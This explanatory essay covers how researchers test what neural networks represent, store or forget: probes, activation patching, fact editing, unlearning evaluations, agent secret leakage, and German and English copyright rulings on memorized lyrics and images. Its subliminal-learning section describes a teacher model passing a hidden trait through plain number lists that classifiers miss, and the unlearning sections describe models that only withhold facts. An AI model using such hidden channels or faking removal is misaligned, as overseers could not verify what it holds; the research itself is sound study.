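h′ = h − (h·w / ‖w‖²) w

If the activations are (3, 4) and a probe reads the direction (1, 0), removing that direction leaves (0, 4). The procedure then trains a new probe on what is left, removes its direction too, and repeats until no linear probe can do better than always guessing the most common answer.

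Elazar's group tested this by having BERT predict a word in a sentence. In the version below, BERT received the whole sentence, including that word, so its accuracy before any removal was about 94%. The last column gives its accuracy after the researchers removed the same number of random directions.

| Property | Probe's accuracy before removal | BERT's accuracy after removal | After removing random directions |
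|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (12 kinds) | 92% | 62% | 90% |
| Whether a word starts a phrase | 85% | 94% | 94% |
| Grammatical relation to other words | 76% | 7% | 12% |

The probe found real information about phrase boundaries, since always giving the more common answer would score only 59%, but BERT predicted words just as well without that information. Removing part of speech did much more damage than removing random directions, so part of speech did matter. The largest fall, to 7%, is the weakest evidence, because removing grammatical relations took out 738 of the 768 available directions. BERT could do little with only 30 directions, whichever ones were left.

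Networks can also keep information about a property that never helped them in training. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2021), Abhilasha Ravichander and colleagues trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, on data where properties such as tense did not help. Probes still recovered these properties well above chance.

However, the network may use the property even when the result is "no difference." The method removes only what a linear probe can read, so later layers might recover the property in some other way. The network may also have a backup, such as two units that carry the same property when either is enough. Deleting one then changes nothing, even though both normally contribute. Yetman suggests running the network repeatedly on the same inputs and intervening on a different state each time, which can reveal such backups.

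A drop in performance after an intervention can mislead too, because the same activations carry many properties. Harding's example is the sentence "The man with the children … at us", where BERT has to choose between "waves" and "wave". To choose correctly, it may need information both that "man" is singular and that it is the subject. If an intervention meant to remove information about whether the noun is singular or plural also disrupts information about the sentence's structure, a worse choice doesn't show which of the two BERT used. Harding therefore requires that probes for the other property give roughly the same predictions before and after the intervention. Removing random directions for comparison controls for how much of the activations the researchers removed, but not for which other properties they removed along with the intended one.

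### Replacing a state

In *activation patching*, a researcher runs a network on two inputs, replaces one internal state in the second run with the matching state from the first, and checks whether the output moves towards the first run's output.

Kevin Meng and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, used a version of this on GPT-2 XL, a model with 48 layers. For a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", they added noise to the starting numbers of the tokens in "Space Needle", which made "Seattle" less likely. They then ran the noisy prompt again but restored a single state from the clean run. The noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points across about a thousand facts. Restoring only the state at the subject's last token in one middle layer brought back 8.7 of those points. The later layers therefore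 respond to something in that state, and a probe's accuracy could not have shown this.

Researchers can also edit a state directly. Yetman's main example is Othello-GPT, a transformer trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello without being shown the board or the rules. It made legal moves 99.99% of the time. When trained on data that left out a quarter of the possible games, it still made legal moves 99.98% of the time on games from the full range, so it hadn't just memorized sequences. Neel Nanda and colleagues (2023) trained a linear probe to read whether each square was "mine", "yours" or "empty". They then flipped one square from "yours" to "mine" by adding a vector to the activations, and the network's predictions changed to fit the altered board.

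But Othello-GPT doesn't always use the board state it computes. Late in a game, it often computes its next move in earlier layers than the board state. Almost every empty square is a legal move by then, so the network can choose a move based only on which squares are empty. A probe could still read the full board state from the later layers, even though that information might no longer affect the move.

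In 2023, Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues showed that patching only part of a state can make a network seem to use information that it doesn't use. Suppose a state consists of two activations, u and v. Activation u is 1 for one kind of prompt and −1 for the other, but nothing later in the network depends on it. Changing v would change the output, but v is always 0. The output therefore never depends on the kind of prompt.

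| | u | v |
|---|---|---|
| First prompt | 1 | 0 |
| Second prompt | −1 | 0 |
| Second prompt, after copying the whole state from the first | 1 | 0 |
| Second prompt, after copying only the direction (1, 1) | 0 | 1 |

Copying the whole state leaves v at 0, so the output doesn't change. But the two states differ along the diagonal direction (1, 1), and copying only the first state's component in that direction adds (1, 1) to the second state. This sets v to 1 and changes the output. The researcher might conclude that the network uses the diagonal direction to tell the prompts apart, when the patch has activated a pathway that the network never uses for this. Comparing the result with a patch of the whole state reveals the problem in this example.

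### A probe built like the network

A researcher can limit the probe to what the network's own parts can do, instead of intervening. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2022) propose in *The Architectural Bottleneck Principle* that a probe should have exactly the same design as the component that would have to use the information. The probe then extracts usable information, where the allowed decoders are the functions that component could compute.

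They applied this to grammar and attention heads, the only parts of a transformer that combine information from different words. A head gives each pair of words i and j a score

αᵢⱼ = (K rᵢ)ᵀ(Q rⱼ)

where rᵢ and rⱼ are the words' activations, and K and Q are tables of weights. It then converts the scores into attention weights. The researchers kept the model's activations fixed and trained new tables K and Q, so that each word's attention would point to the word it depends on grammatically. In "dogs chase cats", both "dogs" and "cats" depend on "chase". These links form a tree, and a three-word sentence has nine possible trees, so picking one takes about 3.2 bits if all are equally likely.

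For the longer English sentences in the experiment, the group estimated an average of 31.2 bits of information about the tree. The probe extracted up to 28.0 bits (90%) from BERT, and 27.7 and 25.5 from two related models, ALBERT and RoBERTa. It extracted much less from an untrained network of the same design, so training had made the trees available to attention. A more restricted probe, like those in earlier research, used the same table for K and Q and recovered only about 23 bits. A probe weaker than the network's own components can therefore underestimate the information those components could use.

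The group then put the attention weights from BERT's own heads into the same calculation, without training anything. None of the heads' weights closely resembled the trees. BERT's heads could extract most of the grammar, but no single head appears to do so. Several heads may each use some of the links. Pimentel and colleagues leave open whether the model uses these trees, because the probe measures only the most that a head could extract.

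### When the decoder supplies the content

A powerful decoder can perform computations that a researcher then credits to the network. If a network's activations preserve the text "17 × 24", a decoder that can multiply could output 408, even though the network never did the multiplication. Yetman compares this to a scavenger hunt. If you get stuck and someone else follows the clues successfully, that doesn't show that you could have followed them too, unless the other person is a child. This is a reason to use a small probe as the decoder, although, just as a child might fail to follow clues that an adult could, a small probe might fail to decode information that the network can use.

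Even a small probe can find the wrong property. Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann trained probes to tell true statements from false ones using the activations of an early Llama model. The probes did well on statements like those in their training data, but their accuracy fell sharply on negated versions, sometimes to below chance. They had apparently learned a property that correlates with truth in ordinary statements. Yetman replies that such a probe still shows correlational information about truth. That is correct for the original statements, but it gives no reason to think the network represents truth as such.

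Interventions don't fully solve the problem either. To show that a network carries out an algorithm, researchers often use *causal abstraction*. They look for a map between the algorithm's variables and parts of the network's activations, then check whether changing a variable has the same effect as changing the matching activations. Most researchers allow only linear maps. Denis Sutter and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that without such a restriction, and under assumptions they consider reasonable, any network can be mapped to any algorithm.

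They assume, among other things, that different inputs produce different states. An unrestricted map can then recover the whole input from a state and compute the algorithm's variables itself. Changing a variable only requires a state from which the remaining layers happen to produce the desired output. In one experiment, the group tested language models with random weights on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the answer is "Mary". The models could not do this task, but the maps still reached 100% accuracy on the intervention test.

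Linear maps may miss information that a network uses, while unrestricted maps find any algorithm in any network. Othello-GPT shows how hard it can be to tell whether linear maps are too strict. The researchers who first trained it probed for black, white and empty squares, and only non-linear probes succeeded. Linear probes worked once Nanda's group changed the labels to "mine" and "yours". A piece's colour is the XOR of whose turn it is and whether the piece belongs to that player, so a linear probe can fail on colour even if it can read both of those facts. The non-linear probe had been doing a small calculation to translate the network's labels into the researchers'.

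Pimentel's approach suggests a less arbitrary limit than linearity, since it allows the decoder any calculation the network's own component could do. Harding likewise counts only probes that could plausibly stand in for the later layers, but leaves open which ones qualify. Atticus Geiger, Harding and Thomas Icard emphasize generalization and prediction in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025). A map that only memorized its examples should fail on new ones, but a map powerful enough to learn the algorithm itself could still pass. Testing on new examples therefore works best alongside a limit on the map or a comparison with a random network.

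### Descriptions in words

Some researchers use a second language model as the decoder. This *describer* receives activations from the model under study, the *target*, and answers questions about them in ordinary sentences. This is convenient, but the describer is a powerful decoder with its own knowledge. If the target's activations preserve the words "Eiffel Tower" and the describer writes "Paris", either model could have supplied the city.

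In *Do Natural Language Descriptions of Model Activations Convey Privileged Information?*, Millicent Li and colleagues (2025) tested popular methods that use one model to describe a target model's activations in words. They found that a system could do well on the usual benchmarks without access to the target's activations, because the input text was enough. In controlled experiments, they used facts about invented people, which they could teach to one model and not the other. The descriptions often reflected information from the describing model rather than from the target.

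Later work found cases where the content did come from the target. In *Activation Oracles*, Adam Karvonen, James Chua and colleagues (2025) trained describers on a wider variety of tasks. These describers could recover facts and tendencies that additional training had put into a target, although the input text didn't mention them and the describers had never trained on activations from a model trained this way. If a describer correctly names an invented person's home town, it can't have got the answer from its own training or from a prompt that contains only the name, so the answer must have come from the target's activations. An intervention would still be needed to find out whether the target uses those activations when it answers.

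### A trait hidden in numbers

The data a model generates can also carry information that only certain readers can use. Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues (2025) found an example, which they call *subliminal learning*. They instructed a "teacher" model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 nano, to love owls and had it generate lists of numbers. They removed any output that wasn't a plain list of numbers, then trained a "student", another copy of GPT-4.1 nano, on the rest. The student named the owl as its favourite animal about 12% of the time before this training and more than 60% of the time afterwards.

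The effect generally disappeared when the teacher and student came from different base models, so training on the same list can change one model's favourite animal but not another's. The effect also didn't appear when the researchers put the lists in a model's prompt instead of training on them, and classifiers could not reliably detect the trait in the lists.

A small example shows how this is possible. A network multiplies its input by a weight w. Output A is 3 times the result, and output B is 2 times the result. Training changes only w, which starts at 1. The teacher trains on output A, which moves w to 1.2, and then generates data from output B. For an input of 1, the teacher's output B is 2.4.

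| | Fixed weight for B | w needed to match B = 2.4 | Resulting A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 2 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Student with the same starting weights | 2 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Student with a different weight for B | −2 | −1.2 | −3.6 |

The first student never trains on A but acquires the teacher's A exactly. The second matches the same data equally well but ends up with the opposite.

Cloud's group proved a general result for small training steps. Let Δ be the change that training made to the teacher's weights, and let J describe how the outputs on some set of inputs respond to small changes in the weights, starting from the shared weights. The teacher's outputs on those inputs have shifted by about JΔ. If the student reduces the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's, its first step is proportional to JᵀJΔ. The overlap between this step and the teacher's own change is

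Δ · JᵀJΔ = ‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0

so the step can't take the student away from the teacher's change in weights, whatever the inputs are about. The argument requires a shared starting point, because the same J has to apply to both. In another experiment, a student learned to recognize more than half of handwritten digits by imitating a teacher's extra outputs, which didn't stand for any digit, on images of pure noise. With different initial weights, this didn't work.

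The lists do carry information about owls in Shannon's sense, since a teacher that loves owls produces slightly different numbers from one that doesn't. In principle, somebody with both teachers' weights could compare how likely each was to write a given list. *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* (Schrodi et al., 2025) traced most of the effect to rare tokens where teachers with different preferences would have chosen differently. Excluding those tokens from training mostly prevented the trait from passing on, and just rewording the prompts usually suppressed the effect.

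## How could anyone show that a fact or a text is in the weights, or gone from them?

Patching shows which internal states matter while a network answers a question. A fact that the network can give without a reminder in the prompt must come from its weights, but it is much harder to tell which weights hold it or whether an attempt to delete it has worked.

### Finding a fact and changing it

Besides restoring single states in GPT-2 XL, Meng and colleagues separately restored the outputs of its components. At the subject's last token, the middle *feed-forward layers*, which process each token on its own, contributed much more than attention did. The group proposed that these layers work like a table of facts, in which the activations for "Space Needle" are the key and a layer's weights turn it into a value that leads to "Seattle".

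They tested the idea by writing new facts into a single layer. Let W be the layer's table of weights, k the key for a subject, and v the value that would produce the new answer. The edit is

new W = W + (v − Wk)uᵀ / (uᵀk)

where the list of numbers u is the key adjusted for how keys usually vary in ordinary text. Multiplying the new table by k gives exactly v. The adjustment is meant to disturb other keys as little as possible.

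Suppose W is just the row (5, 3), and no adjustment is needed, so u = k. The key (1, 0) returns 5. To make it return 8, the edit changes the row to (8, 3). The key (0, 1) still returns 3, but the key (0.6, 0.8), which overlaps with the edited one, now returns 7.2 instead of 5.4. In Meng's experiments, the edited models usually gave the new answer even to reworded prompts, and they mostly kept their answers about other subjects. These results seemed to confirm that the facts were in the layers that tracing had picked out.

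Peter Hase and colleagues tested that inference in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023). If tracing finds the layer that stores a fact, an edit should work best in the layer where tracing has the largest effect for that fact, but it didn't in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights. An edit's success depended strongly on which layer was edited, but knowing the tracing result for the particular fact hardly improved predictions of success. The researchers could overwrite facts in an early layer even when tracing pointed to a later one. With other editing methods, and in other tasks such as erasing a fact, tracing results improved the predictions at most slightly.

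For example, suppose layer 5 looks up the Space Needle's city, layers 6 to 20 pass the result along, and layer 21 uses it. Restoring the state after any layer from 5 to 20 brings back "Seattle", although only layer 5 looked anything up. An engineer could also edit layer 12 to subtract "Seattle" and add "Rome", even though that layer's original weights had nothing to do with Seattle. So tracing shows only that the information passed through a place, and a successful edit shows only that changing the weights there can change the answer.

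Later work has made editing look like even weaker evidence of where information is located. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (2025), Zihao Wang and Victor Veitch searched for the best possible edits to a model's activations at chosen places. Their example concerned truthful answers rather than single facts, and they found that edits at random places could work as well as retraining the whole model.

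Locating facts can still be useful, though. Mor Geva and colleagues found in 2023 that early feed-forward layers add many facts about a subject to its activations, and that attention later picks out the one relevant to the prompt. In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Phillip Guo and colleagues (2024) edited the components that seemed to look facts up. Those edits held up better under rewording and retraining than edits to components chosen for their effect on the output. So some parts of a model seem to contribute more to looking up a fact than others, but a successful edit to one layer isn't enough evidence that the fact is stored there.

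### Hidden or removed

*Unlearning* methods change a trained model's weights so that it stops giving certain facts but keeps its other abilities. Afterwards, the model may have lost the facts or may only be withholding them. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, say that a method has removed the answer to a question only if

I(U(θ); Y) = 0

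Here Y is the correct answer, θ is the weights after training, and U(θ) is the weights after unlearning. In their example, Y is whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. If a different founding year would have led to predictably different weights after unlearning, the weights still contain the information, even if the model refuses every question about the WHO.

Nobody can retrain a large model for every way history might have gone, so Deeb and Roger use an indirect test. They collect facts that can't be guessed from one another and use an unlearning method to try to remove them all from a model. They then retrain the model on four fifths of the facts (628 questions) and test it on the rest (157 questions). The retraining data contains none of the test answers, but if the model had only learned not to output facts of this kind, retraining may make it output all of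 them again.

The main tests used the 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3 and three unlearning methods. One trains the model to do worse on the unwanted facts, another disturbs its activations on unwanted subjects, and the third trains it on wrong answers. The tests measured the *recovery rate*, which is the unlearned model's score on the test questions after retraining, divided by the original model's score after the same retraining. For facts from the model's original training, such as the years of major twentieth-century events, the rate was at least 88% for every method, as long as the method had left the model's other abilities mostly intact.

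Lucky guesses inflate this figure a little. If the original model scored 70% on questions with four options, a recovery rate of 88% would mean a score of about 62%. Guessing alone would score 25%, a recovery rate of 36%. About 81% of the original model's advantage over guessing would therefore have returned. If the facts are independent, that recovered advantage can only have come from the weights.

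In another experiment, Deeb and Roger taught a model the birth dates of invented people by training only the first half of its layers, so they knew where the facts were. After this training, the model answered 98% of the questions correctly. They then applied unlearning only to the second half. Accuracy on the unwanted dates dropped to 35%, even though the weights trained on the dates had not changed. Retraining brought accuracy back to 83%. An ordinary test of the model's answers before retraining would have suggested that most of the dates were gone.

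### What a never-trained control adds

Retraining might raise a score even if the information is not in the weights. The model could get used to the format of the questions or learn that some answers are more common than others. To check this, Deeb and Roger ran the same kind of retraining on a model that had never learned the invented birthdays. The highest score they could get was 31.2%, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. That difference means little, because the margin of error was about 5.5 points and picking the highest score favors chance results. So retraining alone does not explain a score of 83%.

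This control does the same job as an untrained network in an experiment with probes.

However, it does not directly cover the facts behind the 88%. Unlike a model that has never learned invented birthdays, a language model that has never learned any twentieth-century history is hard to find. For those facts, the conclusion depends on whether the questions are independent. The year of one event seems unlikely to reveal the year of an unrelated one, but exam questions on different subjects may have more in common than they appear to.

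The only result that favours unlearning came from birthdays the model had learned in ordinary extra training, where two of the three methods had recovery rates below 35%. If the original model scored 95%, that would be a score of about 33% or less, close to the never-trained control. Deeb and Roger suspect that brief extra training makes shallow changes that are easy to reverse. If so, an evaluation that teaches a model new facts and then removes them will make an unlearning method look better than it is.

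Recovering a fact shows that it was still in the weights, but failing to recover it doesn't prove that it was removed. A model could score low after retraining because the removal method hid each fact in a different part of the network, so that uncovering one would not uncover the others. Probes can also miss facts that are still there. Deeb and Roger note that linear probes do poorly on models treated with the method that disturbs activations, but other researchers have got such models to give the answers.

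### Models that never had the data

For facts learned in original training, the missing control is a model trained from the start without them. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien and colleagues filtered documents related to biological threats out of the training data and trained models with 6.9 billion weights on the rest. These models did far worse on tests of this subject than a model trained on unfiltered data, and about as well on unrelated tasks.

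The group then trained the models further on text about the missing subject. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of this training, more than ten times as much as earlier safeguards added after training, by the paper's estimate. This is what we would expect if the models had to learn the subject rather than just stop suppressing it.

The result is not directly comparable with the 88%, because the two tests measure different things. Deeb and Roger kept the test answers out of the retraining, so any that came back must have been in the weights already. The texts in *Deep Ignorance* were about the missing subject, so a model could learn it from them. If a filtered model eventually improved, that would not show that the knowledge had been in its weights before retraining. If it improved slowly, the knowledge might not have been absent, since something else could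 in principle have been slowing its learning.

The filtered models' training history is the better evidence that they lacked the information, because the researchers knew which documents had gone into training. Someone who applies unlearning to a finished model has to infer what is left from its behaviour. Even the training history is incomplete evidence, since a filter misses some documents and a model may work out a missing fact from others. The filtered models could also use the missing information if it was in the prompt, because filtering affects what the weights hold but can't keep the same facts out of the activations.

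### Secrets kept outside the weights

A deployed language model is often part of an *agent*, a program that can also search documents and use other tools. A private fact may therefore be in the weights, the prompt or a document store, and testers can't always tell which from the answers alone. In *K-Bench*, Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) put invented personal details into one of these places at a time. They looked for the details in the agent's final answer and in five other kinds of text it produced or received, including its written reasoning and its search results.

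In one example, the birth date of an invented man named Robert Gill is in a database. A filter removes the date from the visible reply, so a test that checks only the reply misses it, but the database result that the agent received still contains the date word for word. Two widely used benchmarks, TOFU and MUSE, detected no leak when the secrets were in the prompt or the document store, but the agents revealed them in 22% to 86% of queries. Changing the weights would not have prevented the leaks, because the secrets weren't in them.

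Yu's group tested twenty published methods for removing secrets from the weights, and none demonstrably removed them. Some left the secret easy to obtain, and others made the agent unusable. Only one intervention suppressed the chosen secrets and left the agent working, but it works by corrupting the input, which can't delete anything from the weights. Models trained to refuse also resisted extraction, but the researchers did not count this as verified removal. The best method also varied with the underlying model, so a method's good score on one model is a poor guide to how well it will work on another.

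K-Bench's observer can read all the agent's text but not its weights, which is a realistic position for an outsider. As before, this limits the conclusions. A leak shows that the secret is somewhere in the system, but the secret may still be there if nothing leaks. Two years after Deeb and Roger's tests, researchers had far more methods to choose from, but no published method had passed a test of this kind by deleting the secret.

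### When is a reproduced text evidence of storage?

When a copyright dispute concerns a text that a model produced, somebody has to decide whether the text was in the weights. The program may have fetched it from a website, or the user may have pasted most of it into the prompt. Some texts, such as a list of the months, are so predictable that any competent model would write them.

These explanations are less likely when the text is long and the prompt is short. Suppose a model that had never trained on a song could guess nine out of ten words correctly, which is very generous. It would get a 100-word verse entirely right about once in 38,000 attempts. If another model, without a search engine, produces the verse every time somebody asks for it by title, the words must come from its weights, because the title contains almost none of them. The same reasoning is behind measuring memorization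 by how much a model helps to compress a text.

The best check would again be a never-trained control, meaning a similar model whose training data did not include the song. Courts don't usually have one, so they have to rely on what the parties admit about the training data, how closely the output matches the text, and how much of the text was in the prompt.

A model's failure to reproduce the song is weak evidence that the text is gone from its weights, because a company can train the model to refuse or block particular requests without changing what the weights hold about it.

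### What the Munich court held

On 11 November 2025, the Regional Court of Munich I ruled on a claim against OpenAI by GEMA, an organization that collects royalties for German songwriters and composers. The claim concerned the lyrics of nine popular songs and two models, GPT-4 and GPT-4o. According to Mondaq's *The Historic Ruling Of The Regional Court In Munich*, both sides agreed that OpenAI had used the lyrics in training. In response to simple requests, such as one for a song's lyrics by title, the models produced large parts of the lyrics almost word for word.

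The court concluded that the lyrics were in the models, and that storing them there was itself a reproduction under copyright law, separate from the reproduction in each answer. This held even though the models stored the lyrics only as numerical probability values. GEMA did not have to show which part of a model held them. As BananaIP's *When Chatbots Sing Songs AI Outputs and Copyright Liability* explains, the court inferred memorization by comparing the original lyrics with the output.

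OpenAI had argued that its models produce probabilities rather than text, and that a separate, partly random step chooses the words. This description is accurate, but it is a weak argument against storage because random choices can't supply the words of a song. If the model gives each correct word a probability of 99%, random selection will still reproduce a 100-word verse perfectly 37% of the time, and most other attempts will contain only one or two mistakes. The court likewise held that some invented passages, mostly at the beginning or end of the lyrics, did not make the songs unrecognizable.

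The court also seems right that GEMA did not have to identify a location in the weights. Researchers with full access to a model disagree about where it stores a single fact, but their disagreement is no reason to doubt that the model contains the fact.

OpenAI also relied on an EU exception for text and data mining, which allows some copying for automated analysis. Mondaq's *AI Training Meets Copyright Law* reports that the court applied this exception to temporary analysis but not to a lasting reproduction in a model. The finding of memorization was therefore important to the legal result.

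The same court decided a second GEMA case in 2026, against Suno, a company whose model generates music. Rath (2026), in *Klage der Gema*, reports that Suno has to pay damages. The court again counted memorization in the model as a reproduction. The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026) adds that the court compared the model to JPEG and MP3 files. These formats discard detail and store numbers from which a program can rebuild a close approximation of the original picture or song. The comparison explains why something can be a copy without looking like one, but it fits only works that can be recovered from the model. An MP3 file holds one song that its maker chose to put there, while a model's weights hold traces of a huge number of works, most of which may be impossible to recover.

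### What the English court held

A week before the first Munich ruling, the High Court in London decided a case about Stable Diffusion, a model that generates images from text. Getty Images, a picture agency, had sued the model's developer, Stability AI. Mondaq's *Getty Images vs. Stability AI* explains that Getty had dropped its two main copyright claims by the end of the trial. The first was about copying during training, but the evidence indicated that all the training had taken place outside the United Kingdom. The second was about images the model produced, and Getty says it dropped this claim because Stability agreed to block the prompts Getty had complained about.

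This left a narrower claim. English law prohibits importing or distributing an "infringing copy" of a work, and an article made abroad can count as one if making it in the UK would have infringed copyright. Getty argued that Stable Diffusion was such an article because making it had involved copying Getty's pictures, but did not argue that the weights contained the pictures.

Mrs Justice Joanna Smith rejected this argument. She accepted that an infringing copy need not be a physical object, but held that it must contain a copy of the work at some point, even if only briefly. She relied on an earlier case in which a memory chip was an infringing copy for the fraction of a second that it held data from a computer game. Stable Diffusion's weights had changed through exposure to Getty's pictures, but she found that they had never held any of them.

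The evidence for this finding included a comparison of sizes. One training dataset took up about 220 terabytes, while the weights of an early version took up 3.44 gigabytes, about 64,000 times less. The weights can't store all the training images, as the expert witness said, but they could store some. If a recognizable picture took 100 kilobytes, 3.44 gigabytes would hold about 34,000 pictures.

The experts in the case agreed that Stable Diffusion can produce images "nearly identical" to ones in its training data, and that a network can memorize some items while learning general patterns from the rest. They thought the main cause of memorization was probably repetition in the training data. JD Supra's *AI models trained abroad do not infringe when deployed in the UK* gives an example from the trade mark part of the case, where early versions, trained on pictures with watermarks, often generated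 watermarks. A mark that appears on many pictures is far easier to memorize than any one of the pictures. But there was no evidence that the model had memorized any of the photographs in Getty's claim.

The judge went further and described the weights as "purely the product of the patterns and features which they have learnt". As a general statement about neural networks, this draws too sharp a contrast between patterns and copies, because a picture that a network memorizes is one of the patterns it has learned.

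### Different senses, different evidence

| | GEMA v OpenAI | Getty Images v Stability AI |
|---|---|---|
| The claimant's argument about the model | The lyrics are in its parameters | Making it involved copying the pictures |
| Evidence that the model held a particular work | Lyrics returned almost word for word after simple requests | None |
| Legal question | Is memorizing the lyrics a reproduction? | Is the model an "infringing copy" brought into the UK? |
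| Answer | Yes | No |

The Munich court relied on recovery, treating a model as containing a text if an ordinary request returns a recognizable version of it. This is close to one of the weaker forms of information as knowledge, the ability to reproduce something in a familiar context. The admitted use of the lyrics in training explained how they got into the model.

Getty's argument relied on information by origin, since it concerned the process that had shaped the weights. The High Court held that this history was not enough, and that the article had to have contained the work itself. Getty accepted that the weights didn't contain its pictures, so the court never had to decide what would count as containing one. Being able to recover a picture with a short prompt might have been enough.

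The Suno ruling and the English one, which The Freelance describes as directly contradictory, had different results mainly because of what the claimants had argued and could prove, although the two courts also describe models differently. If Getty had shown that a few words reliably made Stable Diffusion reproduce one of its photographs almost exactly, the judge could have found for Getty on that photograph without changing her interpretation of the law. English law defines copying to include storing a work "in any medium by electronic means", and she had already accepted that an infringing copy can be intangible. If GEMA had shown only that its lyrics were in the training data, it would have had no evidence that the models had memorized them.

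The law did matter in other ways. English copyright covers acts in the UK, so Getty's claim could not cover the training done abroad, where its facts were strongest. In the Suno case, the Munich court also ruled on copying in the United States, applying American law.

The difference between the two senses also affects what a company would have to do after losing in court. Blocking a prompt, as Stability did, stops certain outputs but leaves any copy in the weights. If that copy is itself unlawful, the company would have to remove it with an unlearning method and somehow show that it was gone, or train a new model without the text.

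Both rulings have gone to appeal. Deutschlandfunk's *Rechtsstreit* (2026) reports that OpenAI is contesting the Munich decision, arguing that it rests on a misunderstanding of how the models work. OpenAI says they learn statistical relationships and do not store copies of training data that anyone could simply call up. In the English case, the judge gave Getty permission to appeal in December 2025 on what she called "a pure question of law" (High Court of Justice, *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd*, 2025). Getty was due to argue the appeal before the Court of Appeal in the week that Pinsent Masons published *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*. The appeal concerns the meaning of "infringing copy", so even a win for Getty would not necessarily show that any of its photographs is in the weights.
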